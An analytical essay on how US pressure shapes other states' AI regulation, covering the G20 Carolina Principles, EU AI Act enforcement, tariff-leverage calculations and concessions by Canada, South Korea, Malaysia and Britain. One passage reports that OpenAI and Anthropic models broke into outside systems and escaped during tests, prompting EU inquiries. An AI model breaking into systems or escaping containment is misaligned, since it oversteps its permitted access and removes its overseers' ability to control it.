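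The US got most of what it wanted on new rules, though in softer words. "Reserving" regulation for novel problems would exclude all other regulation, while "focusing" it on them only makes them a priority. Kratsios may have been paraphrasing a text that was already settled, so the different wording does not prove that other countries negotiated the change. A government that wants an AI law can nearly always argue that its existing law does not deal with AI "adequately", and under the Principles that is enough. The ministerial statement summarises the same passage without "adequately". Read strictly, it would require a government to show that existing law cannot deal with the problem at all.

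"Where appropriate" leaves each government to decide when sector rules are good enough. The usual argument for such rules is that a medical regulator understands medical software better than a general AI agency would. The ministers endorsed them as a way to govern the *use* of new technologies, but governing use works less well for frontier models. A model that helps someone write malware is dangerous before any hospital or bank has bought it, and no sector regulator is responsible for the company that trained it. A rule requiring developers to test for such abilities seems to be the kind of "novel consideration" the Principles leave room for.

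The EU could therefore defend the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models under the Carolina Principles fairly easily. The Act's high-risk rules are harder to defend because they apply one law to police software, recruitment tools and many other uses, which is roughly the opposite of a sector-specific approach.

Some passages do follow the American position closely. The ministers said governments should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate regulation, and warned that outdated or inflexible rules can unintentionally restrict innovation. They also promised to address "unnecessary market access barriers", including technology transfer without companies' consent. Greer had accused the EU of forced technology transfer under the DMA six weeks earlier, so he could now cite a text that the EU had accepted. However, in the same sentence on market access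 barriers, the ministers also promised to respect applicable legal frameworks.

The Principles do not mention AI by name or use the word "safety". Canada's other phrase, "public trust", does appear, but as a way to encourage people to adopt new technology.

Lutnick argued at the meeting for letting AI companies train on copyrighted works, but the ministers did not adopt the US position. They left the question to each member's legal system, and listed both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright as doctrines that have helped balance interests in some countries.

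### Why the EU and China could both accept it

G20 texts are not legally binding, and this one contained few demands. The ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. That wording allows the EU to keep the AI Act and China to keep its binding rules on generative AI.

At other G20 meetings in 2026, members were willing to refuse American proposals with more serious consequences for them. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* reports that China objected to several paragraphs of the finance ministers' statement, and that trade ministers failed to agree on forced labour in supply chains or on a US-backed proposal about excess industrial capacity. Forced labour and excess capacity are the subjects of USTR's two largest Section 301 cases, so signing could have helped the US justify tariffs against the signatories.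 Members probably agreed easily in Chapel Hill because the Carolina Principles require so little.

TechRepublic describes China's acceptance as tactical, arguing that both superpowers benefit from weak external limits on their AI companies. This is plausible, but TechRepublic offers no evidence for it. A quarrel would also have been badly timed, because Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington a few weeks later. Chinese state media remained critical of the US. That same week, an account affiliated with the broadcaster CCTV accused the US of using safety boundaries to control the technology.

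Virkkunen gave a reason for Europe not to mind the text very much. She said the two systems are "not so big" a distance apart in practice, because Europe regulates in advance while in the US the constraints often come through court cases (The Next Web, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). According to Axios, which interviewed her for *EU tech chief* (2026), she thinks the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with AI companies four weeks later partly supports her view. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and for a harm as severe as a biological weapon, that differs greatly from regulating in advance.

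The unanimity also did not include South Africa, a founding member, which the US had excluded from the year's ministerial meetings. The phrase "all G20 members", used in much of the coverage, therefore means only the members that the US had admitted.

### What a non-binding text can do

The G20 cannot force a country to repeal a law or close an agency. Stan argues that governments still cite its language when they act at home, and that an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech. For example, an economics ministry that dislikes a proposed AI bill can now say that its own government promised to fill gaps and avoid duplicating existing protections. A US trade negotiator can say the same to a country that is still deciding whether to legislate. The effect is likely to be largest where a government is already divided, but it is hard to measure because there is no record of bills that were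 never drafted.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick called the outcome a "historic moment of unity" that would give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest. TechRepublic was more cautious, writing that the accord might reduce pressure for new AI regulators across major markets. But it noted that companies will still face different national rules and that existing agencies are poorly equipped to supervise autonomous systems.

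The most suspicious reading of the Carolina Principles came from a Fudan University researcher in China's state-run Global Times. In *The "Carolina Principles" Hide a Self-Interested American Calculation* (2026), he connects them to a 2025 White House order that promotes exports of American chips, cloud services and models as a package and aims to get American governance models adopted abroad. He argues that light regulation makes the package cheaper to sell, while export controls keep Chinese competitors short of chips. He warns that developing countries may find AI easier to adopt at first and then become dependent on it.

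The commercial part of this argument is not very controversial. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". The Fudan article is less convincing as a criticism of the text itself, which China had endorsed nine days earlier.

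### The US at the United Nations and in New Delhi

The emphasis on national sovereignty partly suits the US, because the administration objects most firmly to global institutions. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with the US and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence and has no power over any company, so US opposition extended beyond regulators.

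Despite the vote, all UN members met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July to discuss AI governance. It was their first meeting specifically on the subject, as the EU's delegate noted in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (European Union, 2026).

Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The EU attended to promote "innovation, trust and international cooperation", according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen in India for summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The US nevertheless endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, after refusing to endorse the one in Paris a year earlier. The administration evidently will accept international texts on AI if they are voluntary and create no institution with authority over American companies.

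The US argues at the UN that each country should govern AI for itself. By that principle, Canada or the EU may choose a strict law, and the US has less reason to complain about it. The administration could answer that sovereignty does not extend to rules that affect engineers in California, but the ministers in Chapel Hill wrote no such limit into their text.

### The Miami summit

The US plans to present the Carolina Principles to G20 leaders for formal adoption at their summit on 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. The leaders' approval would give the Principles more political weight but would not make them binding. G20 summits normally end with a declaration that all members approve, but at the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, Argentina refused to endorse the text and the US did not attend.

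The US has not invited South Africa to the G20 summit in Miami. It is treating Poland as a full member and has also invited Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that two delegation members complained in the summer that the US was pressing to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender from the declaration. One accused the US of favouring its own interests over those of smaller, developing economies.

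In early December, the dispute negotiators mentioned publicly was about trade. Marat Berdyev, Russia's G20 ambassador, said the draft was at an advanced stage but disagreements remained, according to RIA Novosti's *There Are Disagreements in Talks on the G20 Declaration* (2026). The newspaper that interviewed him wrote that the US wanted the declaration to legitimise some trade restrictions. A deadlock over tariffs could hold up the declaration even if nobody opposes its passages on technology.

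### Direct pressure on the EU

The US has also pressed the EU directly. The clearest case involving frontier models came in April 2025, when the US Mission to the EU sent the European Commission a letter objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bloomberg reported that the administration wanted Europe to reject the code as drafted.

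The Commission published the final code on 10 July, about two months late. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the delay, since companies were also lobbying for changes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the leading American developers accepted a document their government had objected to, which weakens the claim that it was unworkable, although a company may sign because it expects easier treatment from the regulator.

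The visa bans of December 2025 were harsher but concerned a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the US, accusing them of pressuring American platforms to censor Americans. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the DSA. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Rubio threatened to bar others who did not change course.

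Breton had also been responsible for the AI Act while the EU negotiated it, but the administration's complaint was about online speech. He had left office more than a year earlier, so the ban makes most sense as a warning to officials who can still change the rules. The Commission condemned the bans and kept the DSA. A month later, France's National Assembly backed a bill to keep children under 15 off social media, and President Emmanuel Macron said that neither "American platforms nor Chinese algorithms" should manipulate teenagers' emotions (Euronews, 2026). By September 2026, the Commission was applying the DSA to ChatGPT, bringing the dispute over that law closer to AI.

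In June 2026 the US instead offered the EU a strategic partnership on AI as part of an alliance to protect chip supplies in the competition with China, according to Delo.ua's *US Proposes an AI Alliance With the EU Against China*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The one-page draft gave few details, but it named three areas for cooperation and called for AI to develop on the basis of security and fair competition, from mining to chipmaking. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on critical minerals. The two sides do not seem to have announced an agreement on the AI proposal by early December.

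Some European governments worried that the partnership would mainly promote American technology. The US had added to that worry the same month by temporarily barring foreigners, including those in allied countries, from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Virkkunen confirmed that the EU, which was still considering the partnership offer, had held talks in Washington about restoring its access to the models.

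## What the pressure does to other states' power to regulate

A government can regulate a foreign AI developer only if the developer would rather comply than leave. Under US pressure, the government's leverage depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving the market compared with how much the regulating state would lose if Washington retaliated. The EU has more leverage than South Korea or Canada, but less than the size of its fines suggests.

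### A worked example

The table compares the EU with South Korea, which also has an AI law in force, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The figures are for 2024, the last full year before Trump's new tariffs disrupted trade. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion that year, and the AI Act's maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover.

| | EU | South Korea |
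| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine for Alphabet under the AI law | about $10.5 billion | about $20,000 (30 million won) |
| Goods exports to the US | $606 billion | $132 billion |
| Those exports as a share of the economy | about 3% | about 7% |
| One extra percentage point of US tariff, per year | $6.1 billion | $1.3 billion |

The last row is 1% of exports. A ten-point tariff on all EU goods would come to about $61 billion a year, exceeding the largest possible fine on Alphabet in about two months. Relative to the size of its economy, South Korea exports more than twice as much to the US as the EU does, and its maximum fine is trivial for any frontier developer.

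Retaliation is uncertain, so a government would multiply its cost by the probability that it happens. A 10% chance of a ten-point tariff has an expected cost of about $6 billion a year for the EU and $1.3 billion for South Korea.

The example leaves out a good deal. American importers pay the tariff, and exporters bear only part of it, through lower prices and lost sales. The US usually exempts some goods. The EU can retaliate against American goods and services. South Korea would find that much harder, partly because it depends on American troops for its defence. The table also omits the benefit of regulation itself. A rule that prevents one serious cyberattack could be worth more than any fine.

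A developer that pulled its AI out of a market would lose its profit from AI there, which companies rarely publish. Neither the size of a fine nor a company's total revenue in the region measures that loss. Alphabet took in about $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024, but it could withdraw an AI model from the EU and keep its search engine there. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

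The US government itself can also cut off access to a model, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone until the administration lifted the order nearly three weeks later. The order was about security, not foreign regulation, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Even so, foreign governments learned that they could lose access to a model without having regulated anything, a risk the table does not include.

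### What the EU gave up and what it kept

In its 2025 trade deal with the US, the EU made specific promises about its regulations, but few concerned technology. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), published on 21 August, sets out the terms. In return for a 15% cap on most tariffs, the EU promised, among other things, to address American complaints about its deforestation law, its carbon border charge and two directives on companies' social and environmental duties.

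On digital policy, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", which they did not define. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, a charge it had not yet introduced that would make large content companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. The text names other European laws but does not mention the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA, so the US got no written promise about the AI Act. Its only passage on AI concerns the EU's intention to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The framework is also not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out.

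The EU later delayed much of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments approved it later that month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment and police software from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. It also tightened the Act by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

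Europe had strong domestic reasons for the delay. Companies were supposed to show that they complied with the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. European industry had also lobbied hard, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

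US pressure probably contributed to the omnibus. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Commission officials had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration. But the EU delayed rules that also burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, and it did not change when enforcement starts for the general-purpose model duties, which fall mostly on American companies. If US pressure had been the main cause, the EU would more likely have relaxed those duties. The omnibus is therefore weak evidence that US pressure changed the rules for frontier AI.

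Some European critics wanted deeper cuts for their own reasons. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus's changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time.

In February 2025, the Commission also withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Its stated reason was that member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree, and member states' lack of enthusiasm explains the withdrawal well enough. The Commission announced the decision on the day Vance spoke in Paris, which made it look like a concession, but officials must have drafted the announcement before the speech. Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the cause.

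### The enforcement that went ahead

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

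On 1 September the European Commission said it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the US, Europe and Asia. That spread makes it harder to argue that the EU singled out American companies.

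The figure of 30 overstates safety enforcement, though, because the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety and security questions. These covered protection against model theft by people or AI, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

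The Commission's tone hardened after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

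Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal case is uncertain for reasons unrelated to US pressure. The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during testing, so lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If it drops the cases, observers will have trouble telling whether it feared tariffs or had a weak argument.

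### What smaller states did

Most of the clear concessions by smaller states concern digital trade and not frontier AI.

| State and measure | Subject | Outcome | Likely role of US pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's digital services tax | Digital trade | Dropped in June 2025 | Decisive |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | AI, including general-purpose systems | Lapsed in January 2025 | None visible |
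| South Korea's platform bills | Digital trade | Constrained by a trade deal | Strong |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI, including frontier models | In force since January 2026 | Little visible effect |
| Malaysia's trade agreement | Digital trade, with one clause that could affect AI | Signed in October 2025 | Decisive |
| Britain's digital services tax | Digital trade | Kept | Not enough to end it |
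| Britain's AI bill | Frontier AI | Postponed | Plausible, alongside domestic causes |

Canada is the clearest example of a country yielding to a US threat. Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or roughly US$1 billion a year. A one-percentage-point tariff on Canada's US$413 billion of exports to the US would cost about four times as much. The concession restarted the talks but gained Canada little else, as Trump raised his tariff on some Canadian goods from 25% to 35% about a month later.

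Britain, by contrast, kept its digital services tax in the trade deal it reached with the US in May 2025. The tax raises around £800 million a year, somewhat more than a one-percentage-point tariff on British goods exports to the US would raise. Both countries' choices fit the leverage calculation, though negotiations were also easier for Britain because the US had no large trade deficit with it.

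Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025, after years of criticism at home. Trump took office two weeks later, so US pressure did not cause the bill's failure. It may, however, have made a new bill less attractive. Solomon, who became AI minister that May, chose a lighter approach.

South Korea accepted limits on its regulation of platforms but went ahead with its AI law. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, it promised the US that its laws on network usage fees and online platforms would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers. That limits bills that the governing party had proposed to restrain dominant platforms, including Google. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold), to assess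 and reduce risks. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act shows that a smaller state can pass a frontier AI law, but it is little evidence that such a state can enforce one against an unwilling American developer.

Malaysia accepted more detailed limits in the agreement it signed with the US on 26 October 2025. It promised not to impose digital services taxes on American companies or make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund. It also agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement threatens essential US interests. Cambodia, which signed its own agreement with the US the same day, also ruled out digital services taxes.

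One clause in Malaysia's agreement with the US could affect frontier AI because it bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. Malaysia could probably still require a developer to describe its safety tests, but it might not be able to demand a copy of the model. The US obtained this and other promises by offering relief from emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court later ruled unlawful, so Malaysia would have received that relief without making them.

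Britain's AI bill is the strongest evidence that US pressure affected frontier regulation. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the planned bill would have made them submit models for testing by what is now the AI Security Institute. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration. They later decided to prepare a broader bill, after a fight in Parliament over AI companies' use of copyrighted works. The government also wanted American investment in data centres for its own reasons. US pressure seems to have mattered, but there is no public evidence of a specific threat, so Britain may have anticipated one.

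### Whether large markets still shape companies' conduct

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, criticizes the idea that other states can regulate American AI development. He expects the EU to abandon any provision that seriously burdens a developer, because the developer can ask the US administration for help. He thinks foreign regulation works best when politicians pay little attention to it, as happened with European privacy law, and that AI is now too prominent to escape their attention. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage the EU to regulate American AI companies.

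Canada's tax and Malaysia's agreement support Leicht's general point about leverage. The EU's information requests are evidence against the stronger claim that Washington can prevent enforcement altogether. But they don't properly test Leicht's prediction, which is about burdensome enforcement, because answering a questionnaire takes little effort. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a proper test.

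The best-known opposing view comes from Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who named the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions under which one market's rules spread abroad without a treaty. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able and willing to set strict rules. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to operate differently in each market.

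Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. A developer cannot cheaply train a separate model for Europe, but it can release a finished model in one country and not another, as Meta did. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that European rules would spread for some AI products but not all.

Leicht accepts much of this mechanism. He agrees that a condition for entering a vital market can change how companies develop AI, and he calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice an effective tool. He disagrees with Bradford mainly about whether the EU can withstand the political reaction.

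The evidence on companies' conduct is mixed. Most leading American developers signed the code despite their government's objections, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of its models' break-in under the AI Act. But in the year before the Commission could fine them, many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, so the market alone did not make them comply. California's 2025 law, SB 53, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so some of the behaviour that looks like a Brussels effect may be a response to California law.

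### Acting together and controlling inputs

Smaller states could try to gain leverage by combining their markets, as EU members have done. On its own, Estonia could not credibly threaten a frontier developer, but it helped write a law that covers the whole EU market. A looser group would find this harder, since the US could offer each member a separate deal, as it did with Malaysia and Cambodia.

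States can also gain leverage by controlling something developers need. *The Future's Not Set*, by the Substack author guywj, proposes a coalition that pools such inputs, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. The author concedes that the strongest of these, the Dutch machines, has so far given Europe almost no practical leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but this has brought more US pressure on the Netherlands, because the US can retaliate in trade, finance and defence. The coalition is meant to overcome that weakness, but it is untested.

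Chatham House, a London think tank, advises countries to find one or two supply-chain specialities and offer them in return for guaranteed access to advanced models. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that countries keep as much economic and military leverage as possible and insist on the same commercial terms as US companies.

These proposals are mainly about access to AI, and only indirectly about regulating it. A country that uses its leverage to guarantee access to a model has less left to demand safety tests, and it may be reluctant to punish its supplier. Leicht's most ambitious alternative would avoid that dependence by having allied democracies build their own frontier models, for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. If they succeeded, they could do without an American model and would have more freedom to set conditions, but no such coalition has committed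 close to that amount.

Some governments are trying to regulate AI jointly instead. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as Uuk notes, citing the Financial Times. Von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

### Whether lighter rules are in a state's own interest

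A government may also decline to regulate because it expects to benefit. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. Dean Ball previously worked on AI policy at the White House, but the argument does not depend on American interests. If a country cannot influence how companies train a model, it may do better to use the model well and spend its money on defences against misuse. Leicht thinks these countries will suffer some of the earliest harm from misuse because their governments are less prepared.

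In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Bradford argues that fragmented markets, scarce risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting talent hold Europe back more than regulation does. If she is right, repealing the AI Act would not produce a European rival to OpenAI. The argument for lighter rules is stronger for high-risk systems, where compliance falls on many ordinary companies, than for frontier safety duties, which fall on a dozen developers, most of them foreign.

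Lighter rules do not reliably win goodwill from the US government. Canada dropped its digital services tax and still faced higher tariffs. Britain postponed its AI bill, but the US suspended a technology partnership with it in December 2025, partly over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.
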